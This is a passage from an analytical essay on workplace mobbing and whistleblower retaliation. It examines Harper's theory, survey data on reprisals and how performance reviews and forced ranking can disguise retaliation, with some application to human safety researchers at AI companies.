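The two explanations disagree about the top right, where the employer can easily dismiss an employee who would lose a great deal by resigning. A leader who wants someone gone and is free to dismiss them has no need to organise months of shunning. If mobbing requires an obstacle to dismissal, we should see abrupt dismissals there, with little hostility beforehand. But colleagues who dislike someone usually can't dismiss them, and their manager may not want to. The employee might then endure months of bad treatment because resigning would be so costly. If a costly exit is enough for mobbing, we should see long periods of exclusion and criticism even though the employer could have dismissed the employee at any time.

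Harper leaves it unclear whether mobbing requires both barriers, difficulty of dismissal and difficulty of leaving, or only one. Her essay suggests that the difficulty of dismissal gives the employer a reason to start, while the difficulty of leaving keeps the target there as the pressure increases. On that reading, most cases where leaving is hard but dismissal is easy should end in quick dismissal.

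Some staff at AI companies may be in this position, if their employment is at will and they would lose valuable shares by leaving. It is less clear how Harper's account applies to a safety researcher who has just reported a danger. If the company's lawyers think dismissal would lead to a strong retaliation claim, the researcher is in practice hard to dismiss, and the account predicts pressure to resign. If they think the claim would be weak, it predicts dismissal.

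Existing figures fit Harper's claim about limited exit but don't test it. Schools, hospitals and religious organisations were over-represented at the Swedish clinic for mobbing targets, and they are similar to the workplaces on Harper's list. But Leymann blamed the way such places organise work, and the clinic's figures can't show whether Leymann or Harper is right. A better test would take people who do the same work in the same organisation and compare those who are protected from dismissal with those who aren't, then compare those who could easily find another job with those who couldn't. Harper's essay makes neither comparison.

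Harper also applies the claim outside work, to the military and to housing for elderly and disabled people. *Mobbed, but Thriving*, the Stop Bullying Coalition's sympathetic review of her 2013 book *Mobbed!*, describes the same pattern in subsidised housing, where residents may wait years for another home. This is another case in which leaving was difficult, but the claim also needs evidence that mobbing is rarer where leaving is easy.

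### When the accusation is bullying

Harper shares the aim of campaigns against workplace bullying but opposes many of them because of her concern about power. In *The Bully Label Has to Go* (HuffPost, November 2011), she argues that the category is so vague that almost anyone fits it at some time, so whether the label sticks depends on what the organisation's leaders want. She expects it to stick to people such as the whistleblower who is "too negative" or the high performer who is "too demanding".

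Harper gives the example of a worker who files a grievance and suffers retaliation. The worker naturally becomes defensive and angry, and files more grievances. Management can then describe this behaviour as abusive and call the worker a bully. Colleagues who would normally be ashamed to shun someone or gossip about them can now feel they are enforcing a policy. Harper says zero-tolerance rules on harassment, racism and violence can be used in the same way, because an accusation may be enough to justify removing someone. She thinks outlandish accusations work especially well, since people assume nobody would make them without some evidence.

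Harper accepts that some people are aggressive and that employers should intervene. She would have employers discuss particular acts instead of deciding who is a bully. This seems sensible, but her argument can also protect a manager who has humiliated several employees. The manager could describe their joint complaint as mobbing and correctly point out that they had compared notes and wanted the manager gone. An accusation can be useful to those in power and still be true, so somebody has to find out what the accused person did.

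In *Janice Harper* (2012), the sociologist Kenneth Westhues, who studies mobbing in universities, supports her. He distinguishes research that looks for individual villains from research on authorities and cliques who gang up on a colleague they dislike, sometimes with the help of an anti-bullying policy. If a few bullies are the problem, managers should use their authority against them, but if managers and cliques are the problem, more authority will make things worse. Westhues places Harper mainly in the second group and thinks she has good reason to be there.

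In his own work on universities, he found that professors were also more vulnerable if they differed from their colleagues, for example by being foreign or of the other sex, and if they worked in fields such as music or literature, where he considers the standards less objective. This fits Harper's view that groups pick on people who are different. But his endorsement of her argument about anti-bullying policies is an expert's judgement based on cases, so it doesn't show what share of bullying complaints are attempts to remove an inconvenient colleague.

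### Harper's case at the University of Tennessee

Harper's experience at Tennessee shaped her account, and nearly everything known about that experience comes from her side. David Price, an anthropologist who had known her for over a decade, described the case in CounterPunch (2009), relying mostly on what she told him and on a report by a Faculty Senate committee. The university declined to comment because of pending litigation, and Price acknowledged that he did not know all the facts.

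The university hired Harper as an assistant professor in 2004, and by her account her early reviews were very good. In 2005 she raised concerns about the department's record of hiring and keeping women, and took them to the campus equity office. In a 2006 review, she was warned that she might not get tenure because she was not collegial. In October 2007, while the university was considering her for tenure, she reported an employee's behaviour, and the college called for a sexual harassment investigation. Harper says someone told her that tenure would not have been an issue if she had not made the report.

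A college committee voted 9–0 to grant Harper tenure in February 2008. The next month an associate dean rejected letters from outside scholars, saying they amounted to advocacy. Harper, in distress, telephoned a colleague, and the police came to check whether she was a danger to herself or others. The university then banned her from campus over alleged threats to its employees, but let her return after a police investigation. Harper, who was teaching a course on the nuclear weapons industry, was also accused of building a hydrogen bomb and trying to obtain classified information from a student, among other things. The FBI investigated and closed the case, and a federal prosecutor declined to bring charges, citing a lack of criminal activity.

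The investigations damaged her work even though they cleared her. In June 2008 the university's research ethics board withdrew permission for her research because the police and FBI inquiries had put her informants at risk. Her department voted against tenure, and her job ended in July 2009. A month earlier, the Faculty Senate committee had criticised the procedure in a 26-page report, writing that the case gave the "unmistakable impression" that the university hierarchy had decided the outcome long before she applied. Harper sued, and the university settled for a six-figure sum without admitting fault, according to the Stop Bullying Coalition.

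The committee's criticism is the strongest support for Harper's version because it came from inside the university. The case also shows how one investigation can lead to another and do harm whatever it finds. It is weaker evidence that everyone goes along with a leader, since nine members of a college committee voted for her. The order of events is also more complicated than in her later summary. She told Jacobsen that the accusations started when she went up for tenure, because she had reported an instructor's behaviour. In Price's account, the warning about collegiality came more than a year before that report. The warning may have been retaliation for her complaint about the treatment of women, as Harper believes, or the department may have had doubts about her for other reasons.

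The case also doesn't fit neatly into her claim about limited exit. Harper did not have tenure, so the university could end her employment by refusing it, as it eventually did. Even so, the dispute lasted about 21 months after her report. A tenure decision passes through several committees and has to follow rules, and dismissing someone who has reported harassment carries a legal risk. An academic in a small field also has few other places to work. A technology company that employs people at will has no equivalent of the tenure committees and could have ended a similar dispute almost immediately.

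## How often whistleblowers are shunned, marked down or dismissed

Estimates of how many whistleblowers suffer for reporting range from about one in five to more than four in five. A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside it who can act on the report. The high estimates come from studies of people already known to be whistleblowers, and the low ones from surveys that ask thousands of employees whether they have reported anything and what happened next.

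### People already known as whistleblowers

In 1999, Joyce Rothschild, a sociologist, and Terance Miethe published a study of 394 American whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies, reports that 69% of these whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire, and that 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. In an interview, India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (2005), Rothschild instead gave 69% as the rate of job loss among those who had reported inside their organisation, and 84% among those who had gone outside it. The two versions can't both be exact, since the rate for everyone should lie between the rates for the two groups.

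Rothschild said she found these people through a short article on whistleblowers that *Parade* magazine ran in the early 1990s. It printed the free telephone number of a man in Maryland who offered whistleblowers support. He received nearly 1,000 calls and shared the callers' numbers with her. Whistleblowers whose employers had thanked them had little reason to call, so her sample probably underrepresents them.

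Rothschild and Miethe's figure describes people who sought help, which could make job loss look much more common than it is among all whistleblowers. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them lose their jobs. If 50 of those 100 call a support line, along with 22 of the other 900, then 69% of the callers will have lost their jobs, compared with 10% of everyone who reported. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the figure can't be corrected for this effect.

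A more recent study has the same limitation. Kate Kenny and Marianna Fotaki collected data in 2018 from 92 whistleblowers, and Edirisinghe and colleagues report that 63% had been dismissed, 28% had resigned, and 62% had been demoted or given more menial work. If nobody was counted as both dismissed and resigned, only 9% were still in their jobs, so at least 53% of the whole group must have been demoted or given more menial work before they left. The percentages don't show how long before.

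*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 cases of fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It identified who had exposed each fraud from legal documents and hundreds of news articles per case, rather than relying on volunteers. Employees exposed the fraud in 27 cases, and in 37% of those the employee concealed their identity. Of the employees whose names are known, 82% were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The percentages imply 14 people out of 17.

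Those 14 had very different experiences. A management trainee at the energy company Dynegy couldn't find another job and left his home town after threats and a break-in. A new chief executive resigned after forcing his company to disclose its problems, but was running another company within a year. A vice-president of HealthSouth was sentenced to 27 months, so retaliation isn't the only plausible reason he lost his job. The outcomes also seem to rest on the employees' own accounts. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which the whistleblowers "alleged" these outcomes, a word that the 2009 version drops.

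Dyck and colleagues argue that their figures understate how badly whistleblowers usually fare. An employee who expects to be ruined will probably keep quiet, so those who speak up should be the ones with the least to lose or the most to gain. Some had a lot to gain, because US law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered, and three settled cases paid rewards of $35 million or more. On the other hand, the sample leaves out frauds that companies quietly stopped after an employee mentioned them, and those employees may have fared better.

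The employees had no comparison group, but the auditors and journalists did. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at other fraudulent companies. Journalists who exposed frauds, and who didn't work for the companies, did slightly better than colleagues in similar posts. Three years later, 6% had moved to a lesser job, compared with 26% of the others.

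### Surveys of whole workforces

Surveys of US federal employees suggest that most whistleblowers do not suffer retaliation, contrary to the belief that Near and Miceli (1996) questioned in *Whistle-Blowing*. The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, has run these surveys since 1980. According to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 55% of those identified as the source of a report in the 1980 survey said nothing had happened to them. About 11% said managers had given them credit, and about 20% said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it. In 1983, 23% to 24% said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal.

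The rate of retaliation or threats was higher in the next two surveys with available figures. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) found that, among people identified as the source of a report, 36.9% in 1992 and 36.2% in 2010 said that managers had retaliated or threatened to in the previous 12 months. The 2010 survey drew random samples from 24 departments and agencies, and more than 40,000 people answered, a response rate of 58%. About 11% had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Around two thirds of those told someone, and 42.5% of the people who made a report were identified as its source.

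The wording of the question affects the result even within one survey. When MSPB gave identified reporters a list of possible consequences in 2010, 21.6% chose actual reprisal and 13.3% chose a threat of it. Another 2010 figure is lower because it covers federal employees in general, not just identified reporters. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) puts the share who perceived retaliation against whistleblowers at 8.1% in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021. MSPB's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* explains that these surveys asked about practices employees had seen as well as ones they had experienced. Only about 400 people in the 2010 sample, or 1%, said that managers had retaliated against them personally or threatened to.

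MSPB asked those roughly 400 people what form the reprisal took, and they could choose more than one answer. The last column of the table is the 2010 percentage multiplied by 36.2%, which estimates the share of all identified reporters who received each kind of treatment.

| Treatment experienced | Share of those reporting reprisal or threats, 1992 | The same, 2010 | Estimated share of all identified reporters, 2010 |
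|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% | 23% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% | 20% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% | 18% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% | 17% |
| Denial of promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% | 14% |
| Demotion to a lower grade | 3.1% | 14.8% | 5% |
| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% | 5% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% | 3% |
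| Compulsory fitness-for-duty examination | 1.6% | 6.1% | 2% |

Almost a quarter of identified reporters were shunned and almost a fifth were marked down, but very few were dismissed. With a group of 400, the 2010 percentages could be off by about five points either way. They also depend on what employees perceived. MSPB notes that some may have mistaken an ordinary decision for a reprisal because managers explained it badly, and that the law defines retaliation more narrowly than most people do.

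Other broad surveys found similar rates. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite research on a US military base in which 37% of identified whistleblowers experienced some form of retaliation. CFA Institute quotes the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, in which 65% of those who saw wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they faced retaliation. This retaliation rate was 46% higher than in 2009, which implies a 2009 rate of about 15%.

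### Why the rates differ so much

Studies of known whistleblowers overstate the harm if those who suffered are easier to find. Workforce surveys miss people who have left, so they understate it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board found it odd that anyone in its sample reported being fired, since they could have received the questionnaire only if they had been reinstated or rehired.

This omission makes the federal surveys a poor guide to how often reporters lose their jobs, though they remain a reasonable guide to how often reporters meet hostility. In 2010, 400 people, or 36% of identified reporters, said they had faced reprisals or threats. That implies about 1,100 identified reporters, of whom about 36 had been dismissed. If another 100 had been dismissed and never came back, the true dismissal rate would be 11% instead of 3%, while the overall rate of reprisals and threats would rise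 only to 42%.

The studies also count different kinds of reports. In MSPB's 2010 survey, a third of the employees who had seen wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor, while 0.6% told the news media and 1.8% told a member of Congress or congressional staff. Almost any complaint to a manager about waste counts as a report in such a survey. Dyck and colleagues, by contrast, studied people who had exposed large frauds to the outside world. Two Norwegian researchers use an even broader definition than MSPB. According to Edirisinghe and colleagues, Marit Skivenes and Sissel Trygstad count any report of perceived wrongdoing to a manager as whistleblowing. They call this "weak" whistleblowing, and call it "strong" when an employee takes the report further up the organisation.

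Under a broad definition of whistleblowing, a safety researcher at an AI company who writes up a worrying test result every month would count as a whistleblower each time. Nearly all such reports presumably lead to no retaliation, so a low average rate across all of them would be of little use in judging the risk from the one report that threatened a launch.

More than half of the federal employees who reported something in 2010 were not identified, and MSPB's figures on reprisals cover only those who were. If the others suffered no reprisals, the reprisal rate among everyone who reported something would be about 15%. Specialists may find it hard to stay anonymous, because few people could have known what they reported.

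National law probably explains part of the remaining gap. Skivenes and Trygstad found that three in four Norwegian municipal employees report serious misconduct. They consider protection from dismissal stronger in Norway than in the United States or Britain. Norway's Working Environment Act gives employees a right to report misconduct and requires workplaces with at least ten employees to have a health and safety officer. Skivenes and Trygstad also think the smaller distance between Norwegian managers and staff makes reporting safer. Because Norway differs from the United States in many ways, nobody can tell from this comparison how much the law contributes.

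Whistleblower protection doesn't always work in Norway. *Whistleblowing and its consequences*, a case study, follows a man who reported the unethical coercion of patients at a health organisation, first internally and then, when it didn't stop, externally. His employer then tried to move him to a job with no work assignments and dismissed him when he refused. *Whistleblowing and its consequences* describes his treatment as developing into workplace bullying, with severe physical and psychological symptoms. He sued and lost in several courts, even though an external investigation supported his claims. Leymann had described moving people to jobs with no work as a Scandinavian form of expulsion.

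Harper claims that employers resort to mobbing when they can't easily dismiss someone, and a comparison within the United States is consistent with this. Federal law protects civil servants from dismissal for reporting misconduct, whereas private companies generally employ people at will. In the federal surveys, shunning and poor appraisals are common and dismissal is rare, while in Dyck and colleagues' corporate cases, most of the named employees lost their jobs or their responsibilities. However, the federal surveys miss most people who were dismissed, and Dyck and colleagues did not count how many employees were shunned before they left. These gaps could explain some or all of the difference.

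### Superiors, colleagues and bullying

None of the figures so far shows that whistleblowers are mobbed. An employee whom MSPB counts as shunned may have been shunned for only a week. Only a few researchers have asked people about whistleblowing and also asked them standard questions about bullying.

Brita Bjørkelo and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 employees in Norway in 2005. Those who had blown the whistle reported more bullying than those who had not. This comparison is better evidence than a rate for whistleblowers alone, because employees who never report anything are sometimes bullied too. But everyone was surveyed only once, so the bullying may have come first. Someone whose colleagues already treat them badly feels less loyalty to them and perhaps has more wrongdoing to report. Later work by the same group followed people over time and gave preliminary support to the idea that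 reporting raises the risk of later bullying. Bjørkelo's *Workplace bullying after whistleblowing* advises other researchers to check whether bullied employees had previously reported something.

The most detailed figures come from a South Korean survey, reviewed by Edirisinghe and colleagues, of people whom newspapers had named for reporting wrongdoing outside their organisations between 1992 and 2013. The researchers traced 143 of them and excluded those who had quit around the time of the report. All 72 of the rest took part. The survey used a version of the revised Negative Acts Questionnaire, with separate lists of acts by superiors and by colleagues, and asked how often each act had happened in the six months after the person was identified.

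Superiors most often monitored the whistleblowers' work excessively, a little less than once a week on average, and rarely gave them too much to do. Colleagues mostly ignored or excluded them, slightly more than once a week on average, and also spread gossip about them. Physical threats were rare from either group. Many of the 72 whistleblowers would probably have met Leymann's threshold for mobbing of at least one hostile act a week for six months. More than half eventually left because of what happened after they reported.

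The researchers also found that hostility from superiors was by far the strongest predictor of hostility from colleagues. Colleagues were somewhat less hostile when they understood why the person had reported, but the whistleblowers found the remaining hostility just as distressing. Support from government agencies or campaign groups, which can put pressure on an employer but can't make colleagues socialize with a whistleblower, made no measurable difference.

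If superiors set the tone, that would support Harper's account over Leymann's, in which managers mostly adopt a view that colleagues have already formed. The Korean survey can't settle this. Each whistleblower rated both groups at the same time, often years after the events, so someone with bitter memories might give both high scores. Two items, on withheld information and physical threats, appeared on both lists, which makes the two scores more alike than they would otherwise be. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether superiors or colleagues started the mistreatment.

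The researchers left out people who quit at once, so they selected cases long enough to become mobbing. Colleagues have no time to shun a whistleblower who is dismissed the next morning. The 72 Koreans' experiences therefore show what can happen to an external whistleblower who stays, but the survey can't be used to estimate what share of all whistleblowers are mobbed.

### What makes retaliation more likely

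In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that a whistleblower's circumstances probably predict retaliation better than personal characteristics do. The evidence for this is thinner than the total suggests, because the 26 samples also covered who intends to report wrongdoing and who actually does. They also found that personal and other factors were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did, so experiments that ask people to imagine reporting are a doubtful guide to real cases.

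Later research mostly agrees on which circumstances affect retaliation. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that whistleblowers who faced hostile co-workers, supervisors or senior managers suffered more retaliation, while studies of pay and length of service often found no significant link. Results on age and education were inconsistent. Support from a supervisor is therefore arguably the most reliable protection. However, the supervisor who is hostile to a whistleblower is often the one who gives that person a bad appraisal, so a survey may count the same behaviour twice, as both hostility and retaliation. A better test would measure support before the whistleblower reports a concern.

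In the reviewed studies, retaliation also tended to be more extensive when the wrongdoing was more serious or the wrongdoer more powerful, perhaps because those accused had more to lose. If the same pattern holds at AI companies, a safety researcher who says that an executive's flagship model is dangerous would be at greater risk than one who reports a minor fault. But a researcher who believes the danger is serious may also press the point harder and longer, and people may be reacting to that.

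Strong evidence could make retaliation either more or less likely. One theory popular in this field holds that a dissenting minority has more influence if it seems competent, credible and objective, and good evidence should help with that. But more influence doesn't necessarily make a whistleblower safer, because managers can ignore a weak allegation, while a well-documented one may threaten their jobs.

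An organisation's dependence on a whistleblower gives that person power, which may protect men more than women. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a 2008 study at a US military base, found that men with little power were more likely to suffer retaliation, while power made no significant difference for women. Women's risk depended on how serious the wrongdoing was and whether it had affected them directly. Lack of support from others was a risk for both men and women. INFORMS, which published the study, quotes co-author Marcia Miceli as saying that even women with significant power were not protected.

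Later experiments by Timothy Kundro and Nancy Rothbard also found that women were more likely than men to suffer retaliation for voicing concerns. In one, described in *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* (Popovich, 2022), 451 people worked on a group project in a chat that included a fake participant controlled by the experimenters. According to Wharton (2023), where Rothbard is a professor, others saw women who raised moral objections as out of control, however much power the women had. Unlike a survey, an experiment can rule out the possibility that women and men had reported different things. But strangers who share a chat for one task have no careers to protect and no history with each other, so the size of the effect in an office could be quite different.

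Reporting outside the organisation is the predictor most obviously relevant to AI companies, where some concerns have reached the press. Rothschild's figures of 69% and 84% suggest that external whistleblowers lose their jobs more often, and other studies have found that they suffer more retaliation. The usual explanation is that publicity embarrasses the employer and looks like betrayal, but at least some of the link may arise because retaliation drives people to report outside. Most external whistleblowers had reported internally first, as the Norwegian health worker did. By the time they went outside, their managers had usually ignored or rejected them, and some had already suffered retaliation. In the military base study, women who had experienced retaliation were more likely to say that they would report externally next time, though men were not.

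Very little of this research can establish what came first. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 30 collected data at only one point in time, and 31 covered only the whistleblower's side. Twenty-six included American participants. The review also excluded 656 of 1,077 papers because their journals were not on a list kept by Australian business schools. Its conclusion that retaliation remains likely rests partly on groups such as Rothschild and Miethe's callers and Kenny and Fotaki's 92 whistleblowers. The federal surveys are a better starting point for estimating the risk to an employee who is identified after an internal report, and in them the chance of reprisals or threats is about one in three.

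## How a poor review is produced and what it proves

About half of the federal employees who reported reprisals in 2010 said the reprisals included a poor appraisal. Some of those appraisals may have been fair. An honest manager and a vengeful one can write the same review, so a poor review's value as evidence depends on how easily it could have come about without hostility.

### From self-assessment to dismissal

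Public accounts of performance reviews at AI companies are scarce. Built In, a technology jobs site, describes promotion at OpenAI as ad hoc and heavily dependent on managers, with no fixed annual cycle, but this description doesn't explain how OpenAI arrives at a poor rating. A comparable account of Anthropic is hard to find. Some other technology companies publish their review procedures, which follow a broadly similar order, though an AI company may skip or combine steps.

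A safety researcher who objected to the launch of a new model in May, and whose review is due in January, would begin by assessing herself. The software company GitLab's *Talent Assessment* gave staff from 12 to 23 January 2026 to do this. Harvard Kennedy School warns, in a summary of research by Iris Bohnet, Oliver Hauser and Ariella Kristal, that managers who see an employee's own score first may move their rating towards it. A hostile manager can instead ignore the score and quote back any weakness the researcher admitted. But a wide gap between her score and the manager's isn't suspicious in itself. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which combined 115 samples totalling 37,752 people, found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

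Colleagues comment next. Sourcegraph, another software company, has each employee choose two peer reviewers under its *Impact review cycles* procedure. This stops a manager from picking only critics, but one unfriendly peer still supplies half the comments. Where managers can ask anyone, they may ask the engineers whose launch the researcher delayed. An honest manager might also ask those engineers, because they worked with her most. In *Hell is other people*, the commentator lcamtuf argues that peer feedback at large technology companies has little effect on pay or layoffs because the manager almost always decides. If so, hostile comments matter mainly because a manager can quote them.

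The manager then drafts a review with a provisional rating and chooses which of the year's events to mention. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* cites a 1987 study by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia in which supervisors said they inflated or deflated ratings to achieve personal goals. A hostile manager could leave out the fault the researcher found in May and dwell on a paper she never finished. An honest manager might write the same draft if the paper was the researcher's main task that year.

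Managers compare their draft reviews at a calibration meeting. The blog post *What goes down at performance review calibration?* (2022) explains that these meetings are held because some managers expect more than others of staff at the same level. Under University of Colorado Boulder's *Performance Calibration*, a supervisor presents a rating and the reasons for it, senior staff respond, and together they decide whether to change it. GitLab's *Calibration* describes a series of meetings, starting with each team and moving on to larger groups.

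The researcher isn't at the meeting, and the other managers may know nothing about her objection except what her own manager tells them. The manager of the delayed launch may sincerely believe she is difficult, and saying so may be enough to lower her rating. The meeting could also lower her rating for a good reason, such as if her own manager is unusually lenient and people elsewhere with the same draft rating have done more.

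A low final rating often leads to a performance improvement plan, a written list of targets with a deadline. A hostile manager can set targets that depend on other people. If the researcher must get the product team to approve a testing plan within 30 days, that team can make her fail by not answering her messages. But an honest manager might choose the same target, because persuading product teams is part of many safety jobs.

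If she misses the target, the company may dismiss her. The personnel officer who approves the dismissal sees a low rating, a plan and a missed deadline. These are consistent, but that is weak evidence against her because the low rating led to the plan and the plan set the deadline. If the rating was unfair, the plan and the missed deadline are doubtful too.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

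Ratings depend heavily on who gives them, even when nobody is hostile. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of two groups of managers, 2,350 in one and 2,142 in the other. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, who also gave a self-rating. Individual raters' tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in the first group and 53% in the second. The managers' actual performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for much of the rest. These ratings were meant to help the managers develop, so the percentages may differ where pay or jobs are at stake.

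The 62% is the share of variation in ratings that researchers attribute to individual raters. They do this when one rater's scores for someone rise or fall together across different skills and other raters' scores don't follow. Suppose one boss marks a safety researcher down on technical skill, planning and teamwork, and six other people rate her highly on all three. They would attribute the low marks to that boss, who may be prejudiced or may have seen something the others missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 62% of anyone's rating is wrong.

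Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, applied a different statistical model to two large samples. Individual raters again accounted for the most variation, at 55%. But the rater's position (boss, peer or subordinate) accounted for 22%, compared with about 8% in the earlier study, and general performance for only about 4%. Hoffman and colleagues think the earlier method mistakenly counted some of the agreement between people in the same position as performance. The two studies found almost the same amount of variation shared between raters, 31% in the first and 32% in the second, but differ on what it represents.

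Other researchers dispute that differences between raters are mostly error. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may have different but equally valid views of someone's work. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues examined supervisors alone in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, and found that more than 49% of the variation was related to the rater and more than 27% to general performance. They point out that one supervisor may see an employee dealing with clients while another sees the same person managing logistics. A product manager might know a safety researcher through delays, while a research lead knows her through the faults she finds. Both could rate her accurately on what they have seen and still disagree.

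A widely used 1996 estimate put the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee at 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which covered 132 samples, raised it to 0.65, with 0.68 for jobs outside management. Even at 0.65, supervisors would often disagree about who is failing. Suppose two supervisors rate the same staff, each gives a poor rating to the tenth they rank lowest, and ratings follow a bell curve. The second supervisor would agree with only about four in ten of the first one's poor ratings at a correlation of 0.65, and about one in three at 0.52. A former manager's praise is therefore weak evidence that a new manager who gives a poor rating is lying.

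### What forced ranking changes

Some employers limit how many people may receive each rating, a practice called forced ranking or forced distribution. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees against each other by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such practices since 2022. The last three companies also develop AI models, so the change may affect some safety staff. Victor reported in *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* that Google, under a new system, asked managers to put 6% of employees in the low categories, up from 2%.

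With a quota, someone can get a poor rating even if everyone works well and nobody is hostile. The US government traditionally banned forced distributions for its own staff but began to permit them more widely in 2026. In *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026), a whistleblower alleges that US Citizenship and Immigration Services imposed a forced distribution months before the ban ended, artificially lowering employees' ratings. *‘A rushed and complicated system.’ Federal employees say they’re in the dark* (Heckman, 2026) describes managers playing a "numbers game" with a limited supply of top ratings. The federal Office of Personnel Management tells agencies in its *Performance Management Officer Manual* to consider any distribution requirements during calibration. A contributor to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, warns that "guidance" about the curve can quickly become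 a requirement.

A quota also helps a hostile manager, who can say that somebody had to come last. And it gives colleagues a reason to undervalue each other's work. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment in which 160 students, in groups of eight, spent half an hour preparing letters and envelopes, then counted and graded one another's output. A postal worker judged the same envelopes independently. When the students' ratings helped decide who won a $25 bonus for the highest output, the students credited their rivals with about two fewer good envelopes each than the postal worker did. When they earned a fixed amount per envelope, they were slightly generous to each other.

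*The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) describes another experiment, by Eric Cardella, Tamar Kugler and Kyle Mao, in which the threat of removing the bottom half of participants raised output by about 21.5%. But in later games, the survivors shared less money with partners, and took more from them, than similarly strong performers who had faced no threat. Removing people at random changed behaviour less, which suggests that much of the effect came from the ranking. A single session with students is very different from years in the same office, and neither experiment included a dissenter. The results make it more plausible that forced ranking leads colleagues to undercut each other, but they don't show that colleagues would target a whistleblower.

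### Why safety work is easy to mark down

A safety team's greatest success may be preventing an accident. Suppose that a team's work cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%. The chance of a year without one rises only from 96% to 98%, so a quiet year is almost no evidence of how well the team worked. Counting the faults that a researcher finds doesn't help much, because someone who finds none may have tested badly or tested a safe model. Counting test reports would reward people for writing many trivial ones.

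The drawbacks of safety work are much easier to see than its benefits. If the researcher delays a launch by three weeks, everyone on the product team knows it, while the harm she may have prevented remains a guess. Her reviewer might write that she is slow to reach agreement or doesn't consider the needs of the business. Harper predicts a similar criticism when she writes that groups call a whistleblower "too negative".

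Such criticism can be correct. A researcher who treats every minor fault as a reason to stop a launch wastes her colleagues' time, and she can hide poor judgement behind the same uncertainty that a hostile manager exploits.

Yildirim's mathematical model suggests that ranking individuals is a poor way to motivate safety staff. In the model, employees work hard mainly to gain a reputation for talent. If each person's output is a good guide to talent, the employer gets more effort from confidential ratings that compare people with their peers. If individual output is an unreliable guide, ratings that also reward people for their peers' success work better. Safety research seems closer to the second case, but applying the model to safety staff is an inference, because Yildirim models employees in general.

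### What a poor review after a report proves

A hypothetical example shows how much the meaning of a poor rating depends on the frequency of retaliation. Suppose 10% of a company's staff get a poor rating in any review cycle, and 1,000 employees each report danger or wrongdoing. The company retaliates against 20% of them, or 200, and the retaliation produces a poor rating in 60% of those cases, or 120. The other 800 employees get poor ratings at the usual rate, which adds 80. So 120 of the 200 poor ratings that follow a report, or 60%, come from retaliation.

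If retaliation follows only 5% of reports, the chance is 24%, so the same review is more likely to be honest. The last two rows of the table show what happens when poor ratings are rarer, using 6% and 2%, the new and old shares of low performers that Victor reported at Google.

| Reports followed by retaliation | Usual rate of poor ratings | Poor ratings after retaliation | Other poor ratings | Chance that a poor rating comes from a case of retaliation |
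|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 5% | 6% | 30 | 57 | 34% |
| 5% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% |

A higher quota for poor ratings makes a poor rating weaker evidence of retaliation, but it also makes it easier for a hostile manager to disguise retaliation. Nobody knows the retaliation rate at AI companies. The federal figure of about one in three is probably much too high for routine reports by safety staff.

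The percentages also include people who suffered retaliation but would have received a poor rating anyway. If one in ten employees who suffered retaliation would have received one anyway, the same rate as for everyone else, then retaliation caused only 100 of the 200 poor ratings in the first row.

The details of a case can change these estimates a great deal. Suppose that retaliation follows 5% of reports, and that the researcher has had years of good ratings from the same manager. If employees with that record normally have a 3% chance of a poor rating, the chance that her poor rating comes from a case of retaliation rises from 24% to 51%. If her rating was already poor the year before, and half of such employees normally get another poor one, the chance is below 10% even if retaliation always leads to a poor rating.

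Other kinds of evidence are harder to put numbers on, but they can be just as important.

| Evidence | Suggests a manufactured review | Suggests a genuine review |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | The same manager praised the work that the new review criticises | Earlier reviews made the same criticism |
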